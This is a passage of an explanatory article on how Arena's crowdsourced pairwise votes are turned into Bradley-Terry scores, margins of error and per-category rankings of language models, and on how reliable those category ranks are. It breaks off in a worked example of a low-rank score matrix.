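# Reliability of crowdsourced preference rankings of language models by task category

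## How pairwise votes become scores with margins of error

Crowdsourced preference rankings order language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how often people prefer their answers. The best-known rankings come from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes. Visitors can vote for one answer, which is called a decisive vote, or they can declare a tie or rate both answers bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

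Arena uses the votes to produce one overall ranking and separate rankings for categories, which are groups of prompts of one kind, such as mathematics or coding. Separate rankings are useful because one model's advantage over another can vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a third model judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b, 2023 models from OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% of the time on movie recommendations. An overall ranking averages out such differences. But a category ranking uses only a fraction of the votes, so chance affects it more. Also, a preference for one answer to a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is right.

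### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

Chiang and colleagues had Arena's visitors compare answers instead of grading them from 1 to 10, because a crowd that large has no common standard. One person may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 9, but comparing two answers requires no shared scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the method in 1927. It assumes that people judge two things side by side more reliably than each on its own, as *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) explains.

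Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested that assumption on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They ran seven experiments with 100 workers each and randomly assigned every worker either to compare items or to give each item a number. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. When judging the sizes of circles, workers erred 6% of the time when comparing and 17% when giving numbers. For the pitch of piano notes, the error rates were 20% and 29%. Comparing took less time in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors in six. The exception was judging advertising taglines, a task similar to judging chatbots, where the error rate was 44% for comparing and 42% for giving numbers. The taglines had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement among the workers.

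Newer evidence on matters of taste, though, favors comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them.

The way preferences are collected affects the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from people's ratings of model answers disagreed with those from direct rankings 60% of the time. People are also inconsistent when they repeat a comparison. In an experiment from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of model answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first found one answer "much" better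 and 59%, not far above guessing, where they had found it only "slightly" better. With ten people and 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way, but one vote is still weak evidence about two models, so a ranking needs a way to combine many votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each language model i a single number, its score s_i, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

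P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each side 50%. A gap of 1 gives the stronger model 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equals s_i − s_j, so adding score gaps multiplies the odds. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1, even if no one has voted on that pair. A sparse set of votes can therefore rank a long list of models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, many of which will have few battles or none.

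Nobody observes the scores, so they have to come from the votes. Write w_ij for the number of battles in which i beat j. For any candidate set of scores, one can compute the probability of exactly the votes that people cast. That probability is the likelihood:

L(s) = the product, over all ordered pairs i and j, of P(i beats j)^w_ij

Each vote contributes one factor to L, so 60 wins of A over B contribute P(A beats B) multiplied by itself 60 times. The fitted scores are those that maximize L. Software maximizes the logarithm of L instead, which gives the same scores and is easier to handle because it is a sum rather than a product. This calculation is an ordinary logistic regression whose coefficients are the scores. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, uses one row per vote, with +1 for the model in first position, −1 for the model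 in second position, and 0 for all others. The likelihood includes only wins and losses, so ties need an extra rule. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that founded the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between models, and therefore the predicted probabilities, unchanged. The votes determine only these gaps, so someone has to pick a zero point, for instance by setting the average score to zero or by giving one reference model a fixed value. Each category has its own zero point, so a model that scores 1,250 in coding and 1,200 in mathematics is not necessarily better at coding. Each score describes only how the model compares with other models on prompts of that kind, so even the top-scoring model in mathematics might be poor at it.

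### A worked example

This example uses three models, A, B and C, with 100 decisive votes on each pair. The counts in the second column are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Pair | Votes | Fitted gap in score | Predicted odds | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 0.283 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| B against C | 70 to 30 | 0.710 | 2.03 to 1 | 67% |
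| A against C | 70 to 30 | 0.993 | 2.70 to 1 | 73% |

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a short procedure for computing the fitted gaps. It works with strengths, where a model's strength is exp(score), and starts every model at 1. Each step replaces a model's strength with a fraction. The numerator adds up, for every win, the opponent's strength divided by the two models' combined strength. The denominator adds up, for every loss, 1 divided by that combined strength. For A, the first step gives (60 × ½ + 70 × ½) / (40 × ½ + 30 × ½) = 65/35, or 1.86. Using that value, the same step gives 1.69 for B and then 0.76 for C. After more rounds, the strengths, scaled so that their product is 1, settle at 1.53, 1.15 and 0.57. Their logarithms are the scores: 0.425 for A, 0.142 for B and −0.568 for C.

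The predicted shares all differ from the observed shares because no single set of scores fits all three results exactly. The first two pairs alone imply that A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 to 1, which is a 78% chance, but A won 70 of 100. The fit spreads this disagreement over all three pairs. It still reproduces each model's total number of wins. For example, A's predicted 57 and 73 wins add up to the 130 battles that A won.

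The procedure fails when the votes are too sparse. A model that has won all its battles gets an infinite score, because raising any finite score would make its record more probable. More generally, Newman notes that the likelihood has a maximum only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other. This is rarely a problem in a large overall ranking, but it can be in a small category with a newly added model.

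### The Arena scale, and how Elo differs

An Arena score is a Bradley-Terry score multiplied by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, plus a constant. The factor comes from chess ratings and makes a gap of 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 10-point lead means a 51.4% chance of winning, 50 points means 57%, 100 points 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. In the example above, A leads B by 49 points and C by 172. The constant is a convention. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) mention in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena used it to hold one older model, Mixtral-8x7b, at 1,114.

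Ten points look like something on a leaderboard. In use they amount to about three more wins than losses in a hundred battles.

People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system of Arpad Elo, and until December 2023 Arena did compute them that way. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but never fits all the games together. It changes the two players' ratings after each game:

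new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo formula, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K scales how much the ratings change after each result. Chess uses K values such as 32 for newcomers and 16 for experienced players, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023).

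Elo scores depend on the order of battles and favor the most recent winner. For example, two models, A and B, start at 1,000 with K = 32 and win one battle each. If A wins the first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favorite, with an expected result of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second battle. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. If B had won first, A would have ended with the higher score. A joint fit gives the two models equal scores in either order.

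Recent games count more in Elo ratings. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes between two models and shuffled them into different orders. When the better model won 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won 51%, a single order could easily put the wrong model ahead, and larger values of K, which controls how much each game changes a rating, made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orders fixed most of the problem. Arena used a similar method, with 1,000 random orders, before it switched to the Bradley-Terry model.

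The joint fit assumes that models stay the same, but companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. When LMSYS switched to the joint fit, it separated two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, whose votes it had previously combined. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap of 49 points between versions that users had seen as one model.

### How large the margin of error is

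Scores based on a limited number of votes have some error, and in the simplest case we can calculate its size by hand. Suppose two evenly matched models, A and B, have n direct decisive votes between them. If A wins a share p of the votes, the estimated gap in score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The standard error of p (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1/(2√n) for p near one half. The log-odds rise with p at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 when p is one half, so their standard error is 4 times 1/(2√n), or 2/√n.

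A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. (If one repeated the voting many times and built an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.) Half its width is 3.92/√n in log-odds, and multiplying by 173.7 converts that to Arena points:

margin of error ≈ 681/√n Arena points

The last column of the table gives how often B will rank above A, based on the same standard error, if A is really 10 points better.

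| Direct decisive votes | Margin of error, in Arena points | Chance that a model 10 points weaker leads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 18% |
| 4,600 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.2% |

It takes about 4,600 votes to bring the margin of error down to 10 points, but that is too few to reliably detect a 10-point gap. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the estimate will fall below 10 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero, you need about 9,500 votes.

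Few pairs of models ever get that many direct battles. The Bradley-Terry model therefore also uses battles against other models, but these indirect comparisons are less precise. If A and B have each played C but not each other, the estimated gap between A and B includes the errors in both of their gaps with C. It takes four such indirect votes to match the precision of one direct vote between evenly matched models. A model with N decisive votes spread over many well-measured opponents of similar strength has a margin of about 681/√N on its own score, and the gap between two such models has a margin √2 times as large. In the December 2023 ranking, vote counts ranged from 1,041 for PPLX-7B-Online to 15,974 for one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ignoring ties and lopsided battles, the formula gives those two models margins of roughly 21 and 5 points.

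LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the site's rankings, comes with a sample run on a public set of about 140,000 battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points and a margin of error of 6.5. An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1,098 and a margin of 16, and Grok 4 is third with 1,093 and a margin of 15. The gap between first and second is about 26 points, which is more than their two margins added together. Second and third are only 4.5 points apart, and if their errors are independent, that gap has a margin of about 22 points, so the votes give little evidence about which model is better. Judging a whole list of ranks is harder than judging one pair, because with many comparisons some will be wrong by chance.

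Splitting the votes into categories widens the margins of error. If the votes are divided into ten equal categories and each is fitted separately, each fit has a tenth of the votes. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so it grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Two models with 10,000 direct votes have a margin of 7 points overall and 22 points in every category. To get the old precision back in each category, Arena would need ten times as many votes. Readers of category rankings often want to know whether A's lead over B is larger in mathematics than in coding. Each of those leads has a margin of 22 points, and the difference between them has a margin of 30. A model could be 20 points better at one task than its overall rank suggests, and there would quite likely be too few category votes to show it.

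### The bootstrap

The formula above covers one pair of equal models. For a full ranking, with ties and uneven numbers of battles, the margins of error can be estimated with the bootstrap. From a file of 10,000 votes, the computer draws 10,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to this sample to get a score for each model. It repeats this many times (100 times in *SciArena*) and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of each model's scores. If a score varies a lot between samples, it would also vary a lot with fresh votes.

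Quicker formulas approximate the same intervals. Chiang and colleagues compared one of them, the "sandwich" estimator, with the bootstrap on 213,576 real votes and in simulations. The intervals often looked identical, and they chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower in large samples. Arena's current software also uses a formula instead of resampling.

Both approaches usually treat votes as independent. This assumption is not quite right, because 240,000 votes came from 90,000 people. Many people voted more than once, and someone who prefers brief answers will favor them each time. Resampling voters instead of individual votes would account for this and tend to widen the intervals.

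### Precision, fit and validity

A confidence interval measures a ranking's **precision**, meaning whether the ranking would come out the same if Arena collected new votes from the same kind of people on the same kind of prompts. More votes always improve precision. Two other questions about a ranking matter at least as much, and more votes do not guarantee a favorable answer to either.

**Fit** is how well one score per model describes the votes. In the worked example, the predicted win rate for A was 73% and the actual rate was 70%, but a gap that small can easily arise by chance with 100 votes on a pair. The fit is worse if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Every model has then won 100 of its 200 battles, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by ten percentage points each time. With a million votes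 in the same proportions, the confidence intervals would be tiny but the predictions would be just as wrong. The scores would also depend on how often each pair meets. If A met B more often than it met C, A would rank first.

Chiang and colleagues point out that the sandwich intervals remain valid in such a case, but the intervals cover only the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. Checking whether those scores describe any actual pair of models requires comparing the predicted and observed results for that pair.

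**Validity** means that the votes measure what the category's name suggests. A mathematics ranking records which answers people preferred on mathematics prompts, but most readers will take it as a ranking of mathematical ability. The two could match if voters check the answers, but they could also differ.

In an early check on votes in general, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a random sample of battles again, without seeing the models' names and with time to look up facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The team attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, the voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the wins, while two students who judged them again gave it 89% and 87%. On the Arena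 scale, that is a lead of about 250 points according to the voters, and about 370 and 330 according to the students. Random carelessness generally makes models look more alike than they are, because it pulls win rates toward 50%. A taste that most voters share, such as one for long and confident answers, can do more harm by putting the less accurate model first. More votes will then narrow the margin of error without correcting the order.

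## Arena's category leaderboards, from a vote to a rank

LMSYS, a research group centered on the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in April 2023. Arena has since become a company and says it earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. The site got a new interface in May 2025 and its present name in January 2026. When Arena released the full history of its rankings, it noted that the average score of the top five models had risen from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. If the scale is accurate across a gap that large, the leaders of 2023 would win about one battle in twenty against the current leaders. The overall text ranking that Arena (2026) published on November 22, 2026 covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

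Suppose a visitor asks for the monthly payment on a $20,000 loan and a short Python function that computes it. The visitor's vote on the answers goes through several steps before it affects a model's rank, and most of those steps involve a choice that could have been made differently.

### Choosing the two models

The site first picks two models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, publicly available models typically have equal chances of being picked, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. The other battles can include an unreleased model that a company is testing privately.

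Earlier rules were less even. Under one of them, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after that, while the top ten models had a weight of 3. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues described a rule that favored the pairs about which one more vote would reveal most:

chance of picking a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and v is the estimated variance of its results. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after one more battle. If two pairs have the same variance and one has had ten times as many battles, the rule picks that one about a thirtieth as often. In a simulation based on real votes, random picking needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley-Terry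 scores, which determine the ranking.

Uneven sampling can distort the scores where the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, so Arena divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair of models. A vote on a pair drawn twice as often gets half the weight. Arena states that the scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling, but the weights correct only for how often pairs are drawn, not for who voted or what they asked. For example, a model added in November has no votes on prompts from earlier months.

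### The vote, the follow-up and the tie

Once the visitor with the loan has voted, the site reveals the models' names, and the conversation can continue with two new models. Both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side, so the two models no longer start from the same text.

These follow-ups are common. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April 17 to July 25, 2025, reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation and that the longest chain had 118 votes. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes than in first ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less from the first vote to the second if the answer it had to continue came from another Gemini model. Since all of these votes count toward the scores,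 a model's score depends partly on which models wrote the answers it had to continue.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analyzed the 135,634 votes that LMArena released from those months and found that 27.5% were ties, including "both bad" votes. If the fit counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS did in 2023, ties bring scores closer together. For example, a model that wins 60 battles and loses 40 has an implied lead of 70 points, but adding 38 ties reduces that lead to 51.

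Arena's rankings show a shrinkage of about this size. In mid-November 2026, the top model on Arena's overall ranking had 4,273 votes and led the fourth model by 19 points. In Arena's version of the ranking without ties, the top model has 3,309 votes and the gap between the same two positions is 24 points. About 23% of the top model's votes were ties, and the gap with ties is about 21% smaller. The margins of error shrink along with the gaps, so counting ties changes the scale more than the strength of the evidence. It also has an odd effect on difficult prompts. If both models get the loan payment wrong and the visitor rates both bad, that vote makes the two models look more alike, just as if both had been right.

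### Filtering, and an early check of the votes

Arena excludes some votes before calculating its rankings. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that named a model or company, since a voter who knows which model is answering can vote for the brand. An automatic filter also flagged 3% of requests as unsafe.

The team also tried to detect abnormal visitors by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, to find people who kept voting against the usual result. They tested this on 25 visitors whose input was repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 normal ones. At one setting, the method caught 13 abnormal visitors and wrongly flagged one normal visitor. According to the team, the abnormal visitors it missed behaved normally some of the time.

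The main early evidence for the quality of the remaining votes comes from Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes checking each of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues took the agreement rates to confirm that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, and two people who usually pick the same model will often agree by chance. The last column below shows that chance agreement, estimated from the share of wins each side gave GPT-4-Turbo, ignoring ties.

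| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and first student | 73% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13b | Voters and second student | 78% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13b | The two students | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and first student | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and second student | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two students | 79% | 76% |

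With so few battles, each rate is uncertain by at least seven percentage points either way. Even so, in the table, voters and students agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was much better than either opponent. They agreed on which battles the weaker model had won only somewhat more often than chance, and in one comparison no more often than chance. The check supports the order of models that are far apart, but it provides little evidence about the order of close ones, such as the leading models on today's rankings.

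### Tagging the prompt

A language model then assigns most categories by reading the prompt, and one prompt can belong to several. The loan prompt would probably count as both mathematics and coding, and perhaps as a "hard prompt". In the 2025 data, the shares of the seven categories that LMArena lists add up to 134%, so many votes count toward more than one category ranking.

| Category | Share of prompts | Tagger's precision | Tagger's recall |
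|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | 79% | 60% |
| Coding | 25.8% | – | – |
| Instruction following | 21.0% | 89% | 70% |
| Multi-turn | 17.8% | – | – |
| Long query | 13.5% | – | – |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | 88% | 86% |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | 83% | 90% |

Precision is the share of tagged prompts that belong in the category, and recall is the share of prompts in the category that get tagged. To measure them, LMArena had four large language models label a small set of prompts and counted a label as correct if at least two of them gave it. The figures therefore measure agreement with other models, not with people.

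For mathematics, the 83% is probably too high for the live site. The test results, including 97% accuracy, imply that about 11% of the test prompts were mathematics, but the tagger marks only 6.9% of prompts on the live site. The live site therefore has more non-mathematical prompts, which cause the false alarms, for each mathematical one. If the tagger's error rates are the same in both places, only about 70% of the prompts in the mathematics category belong there by the test's standard. A model that leads another by 50 points on mathematics prompts and is level with it on the rest would then lead by about 35 points in the category.

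Changing the tagger can also change a category. In 2025 LMArena replaced Llama-3-70B with DeepSeek-V3 as the tagger. For the instruction-following category, precision rose from 57% to 89%, recall fell from 89% to 70%, and the category shrank noticeably. A model's rank in that category could have moved at that time without any change to the model.

There are now more categories than the table lists. In November 2025, LMArena added an "expert" ranking for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts and eight occupational rankings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One of the eight, "Mathematical", is separate from the older mathematics category, so two people quoting an Arena rank in mathematics may mean different rankings. Of the categories whose sizes are easy to compare, the occupational category for software and IT is the largest, with 3,086,586 votes on November 22, 2026, a third of the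 overall total (Arena, 2026).

### Scores and margins on the published rankings

Arena's software now fits the votes separately for the overall ranking and for each category. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, "typically more", before Arena lists it. The formula 681/√N gives a margin of about 22 points for 1,000 votes. Mathematics made up 7.9% of the November total. At that share, the model would have 79 mathematics votes and a margin of about 77 points in that category.

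The formula is an approximation, but it matches the published margins well. In mid-November 2026, the top model on Arena's overall ranking had a score of 1,526 with a margin of 10, based on 4,273 votes, and the formula also gives 10. The second model had 20,779 votes and a margin of 5. Most others in the top ten had margins between 3 and 6.

The November 22 mathematics ranking covers 410 models and draws on 726,401 votes. Arena (2026) puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,537 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,530 each. The fifteenth model has 1,504. The page shows no margins, but the formula gives rough estimates. A model with 20,000 votes overall would have about 1,600 in mathematics and a margin of 17 points, and a model with 80,000 overall would have a margin of 9. If the leader and its rivals each have a margin of 17, the gap between any two has a margin of 24. The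 leader would then be clearly ahead only of the models from tenth place down.

LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026) listed 859,697 votes in the coding category on January 12, 2026. The top three models scored 1,538, 1,524 and 1,520, with margins of error of 11, 7 and 10 points.

### From intervals to ranks

The last step turns scores into ranks. Until November 2025, Arena published one cautious rank per model, equal to 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Several models could share first place. Chiang and colleagues showed that if the intervals are wide enough to contain all the true scores at once with 95% probability, then with at least that probability no model is ranked worse than its true rank, though many may be ranked better.

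On November 14, 2025 LMArena announced a new method, which reports two things. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, without ties. The rank spread gives a best and a worst rank, which Arena defines as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

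The best rank is the same as the old cautious rank. The top four models in the mid-November 2026 overall ranking are a good test of the rule.

| Raw rank | Company | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3 to 10 |

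No model's lower limit is above the first model's upper limit of 1,536, so the first model's best rank is 1. Two other models have upper limits above its lower limit of 1,516, so its worst rank is 3. The third model's upper limit is 1,517, just high enough to overlap with the first model's range, so the third model's rank spread includes first place.

The votes can separate the first model from the third, even though their intervals overlap. The gap is 15 points, and if the two errors are independent, its margin is √(10² + 6²), or 11.7. The interval for the gap therefore runs from about 3 to 27 points and excludes zero. The two models' intervals overlap because the gap is smaller than the sum of their margins, which is 16. The gap's own margin is smaller than that sum because both scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. When the two margins are equal, the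 intervals separate only when the gap is 2 margins wide, but 1.41 margins are enough to exclude zero. As a test of a single pair, treating overlapping intervals as a tie would wrongly separate two equal models about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, but it would also miss many real differences.

Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser standard. The first model's spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth's is 3 to 10, so they count as tied because either could be third. But their intervals don't touch, so they couldn't both be third at once.

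The rule's caution about single pairs is somewhat justified, because ranking 427 models implies more than 90,000 pairwise claims. But Arena's published margins are the size of separate 95% intervals, one for each model. The joint intervals that the 2024 guarantee requires would be much wider, so the spreads have no stated probability of all being right at once.

Rank spreads can be very wide within categories. The leader in one of Arena's category rankings from late 2026 has 1,022 votes, a margin of 19 points and a rank spread of 1 to 13.

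### What people ask

The meaning of each category depends on the prompts visitors type. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts in the 2025 release by topic. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, a clustering program grouped the descriptions into 400 narrow topics, and another model, with manual corrections, arranged those into 53 broader topics and 8 fields. Software and AI development made up about 30% of all prompts. A model that is 40 points better than a rival on those prompts, and equal to it on everything else, would therefore lead by about 12 points overall.

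The mathematics category is mixed too. A language model classified only 2,773 (35%) of the 8,035 prompts with that tag as having a well-defined, verifiable answer. So for most of the category, "the better answer" can't simply mean the correct one.

More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters named a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% for all prompts, even though the two replies often hardly differed. Jung and colleagues read the 79% as a sign of arbitrary choices that add noise, but the figure alone doesn't show that. Voters may consistently prefer a warmer or shorter greeting, which would favor particular models. One could test this by checking whether the same models keep winning.

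Another 205 prompts asked, with minor changes in wording, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models. These prompts are only 0.15% of the whole release and hardly affect it, but they could matter in a small category. If all of them had the mathematics tag, they would make up 2.6% of that category, and a model whose training covered this one question would win many of those battles without being better at anything else. The usual margins of error are calculated as if the 205 prompts were separate pieces of evidence.

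### How far category rankings differ from the overall one

Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each of the 53 broader topics by their share of wins, leaving out ties, and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web frontends (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

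These correlations have no error bars, and some of the differences between them must be noise. A rough calculation shows how much to expect. The release covers 53 models, so an average topic has about 70 decisive votes per model, which gives a win rate a standard error of 6 percentage points. If the models' true win rates were the same in every topic, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, sampling noise would still reduce the average correlation with the overall ranking to about 0.85. The correlation for a single topic would usually fall between 0.75 and 0.91, and the lowest of 53 topics would typically be near 0.73.

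By this measure, chance alone can explain the 0.76 for simple queries. The 0.70 for web frontends is borderline for a topic of average size, but this topic probably has more votes than average because software prompts are so common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The 0.60 for data processing is too low for chance to explain in an average topic, but chance could just explain it in a topic with half the average number of votes. However, the calculation assumes a spread of 10 points and doesn't quite reproduce the values above 0.93. Jung and colleagues also smoothed the win rates, which moves a rate based on few votes toward a default value. If that default was the model's own overall win rate, smoothing would make the rankings for small topics look more like the overall ranking than they are.

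They did repeat their sorting of prompts with different numbers of clusters, and 86% of prompts stayed in the same kind of topic, either one whose ranking differed strongly from the overall ranking or one whose ranking differed little. That is reassuring about the topics, but every repetition used the same votes, so a chance pattern in the votes would have appeared each time. A better test would split each topic's votes at random into two halves and rank the models on each. If a topic's two rankings agree no better with each other than with the overall ranking, there is no evidence that the topic has a distinct ranking.

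None of the eight Claude models in the release was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Even if the order were completely random, three or more of the eight would reach the top five only about 2% of the time. With 53 topics and several companies, a 2% coincidence is expected somewhere. Still, it happened in the topic that already had the lowest correlation, and a strength shared by related models is a natural explanation.

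The largest deviation Jung and colleagues found was in mathematics, where MiniMax-M1 had 138 wins and 30 losses and ranked first, compared with 19th overall. Its win rate in mathematics was more than 8 standard errors above its rate elsewhere, a gap that chance can't explain even among thousands of combinations of model and topic. But Arena's own rankings of November 22, 2026, which use many more votes, show almost no such deviation.

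| Model | Overall rank, of 427 | Mathematics rank, of 410 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 214 | 208 |
| o3-mini (High) | 215 | 163 |
| QwQ-32B | 253 | 212 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 160 |
| ChatGPT-4o Latest | 101 | 167 |

In mathematics, Arena places MiniMax-M1 well behind two other models from the 2025 release, o3 at 90th and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 104th. Jung and colleagues used their own topic instead of Arena's tag, and they used plain win rates, which favor models that faced weak opponents. Arena's fit corrects for the strength of opponents and can also adjust for the style of the answers. Any of these differences could explain why the two analyses disagree. A result can be far too large to be due to chance and still depend on how the category is defined.

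The other four models in the table move a lot, in a pattern that makes sense. OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which work through a problem at length before answering, rank 52 and 41 places higher in mathematics than overall. GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-4o, which answer directly, rank 64 and 66 places lower. In that part of the overall ranking, 66 places correspond to nearly 40 points, which is more than the 10 to 15 point margin of error for a model with a few thousand mathematics votes.

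## Thirty models in ten categories: which ranks the votes can establish

A difference of 40 points can be detected even in a small category, but many ranks depend on much smaller gaps. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) studied how many of those ranks the votes can establish. They took Arena's 2025 release of about 140,000 votes, kept the 30 models with the most battles, and assigned each battle to one of ten categories. That left 81,150 votes. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so across ten categories there are 4,350 combinations of pair and category, with an average of about 19 votes each.

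Nineteen direct votes between two equally strong models give a margin of error of about 156 points. The Bradley-Terry model reduces this margin because it also uses indirect comparisons. In an average category, each language model has about 540 votes, so its score has a margin of about 29 points. The difference between two models' scores has a margin of about 41 points, more than twice the difference between the first and fourth models on Arena's overall ranking.

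Li and colleagues use votes from other categories to improve the estimates for one category, which is called pooling, but each category can still have its own order. Their approach falls between fitting the ten categories separately and fitting a single ranking to all the votes. A single ranking would have ten times as many votes for each model as a separate fit, but the order would be the same in mathematics as in creative writing.

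### A few abilities behind ten rankings

Their method starts from a matrix of scores with one row per category and one column per model, and assumes that this matrix has low rank. ("Rank" here is a term from algebra, unrelated to a model's place in a ranking.) In a matrix of rank r, every row is a mixture of the same r rows. In other words, each model has r abilities, and each category gives those abilities its own weights. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026), a companion paper by the same three authors, suggests reasoning, coding, instruction following and style as plausible abilities, although the method only finds patterns and doesn't name them.

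The scores below are invented. They are in Arena points and form a matrix of rank 2. Coding depends only on technical ability, creative writing only on writing ability, and instruction following equally on both.

| Category | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 20 | −20 | −60 |
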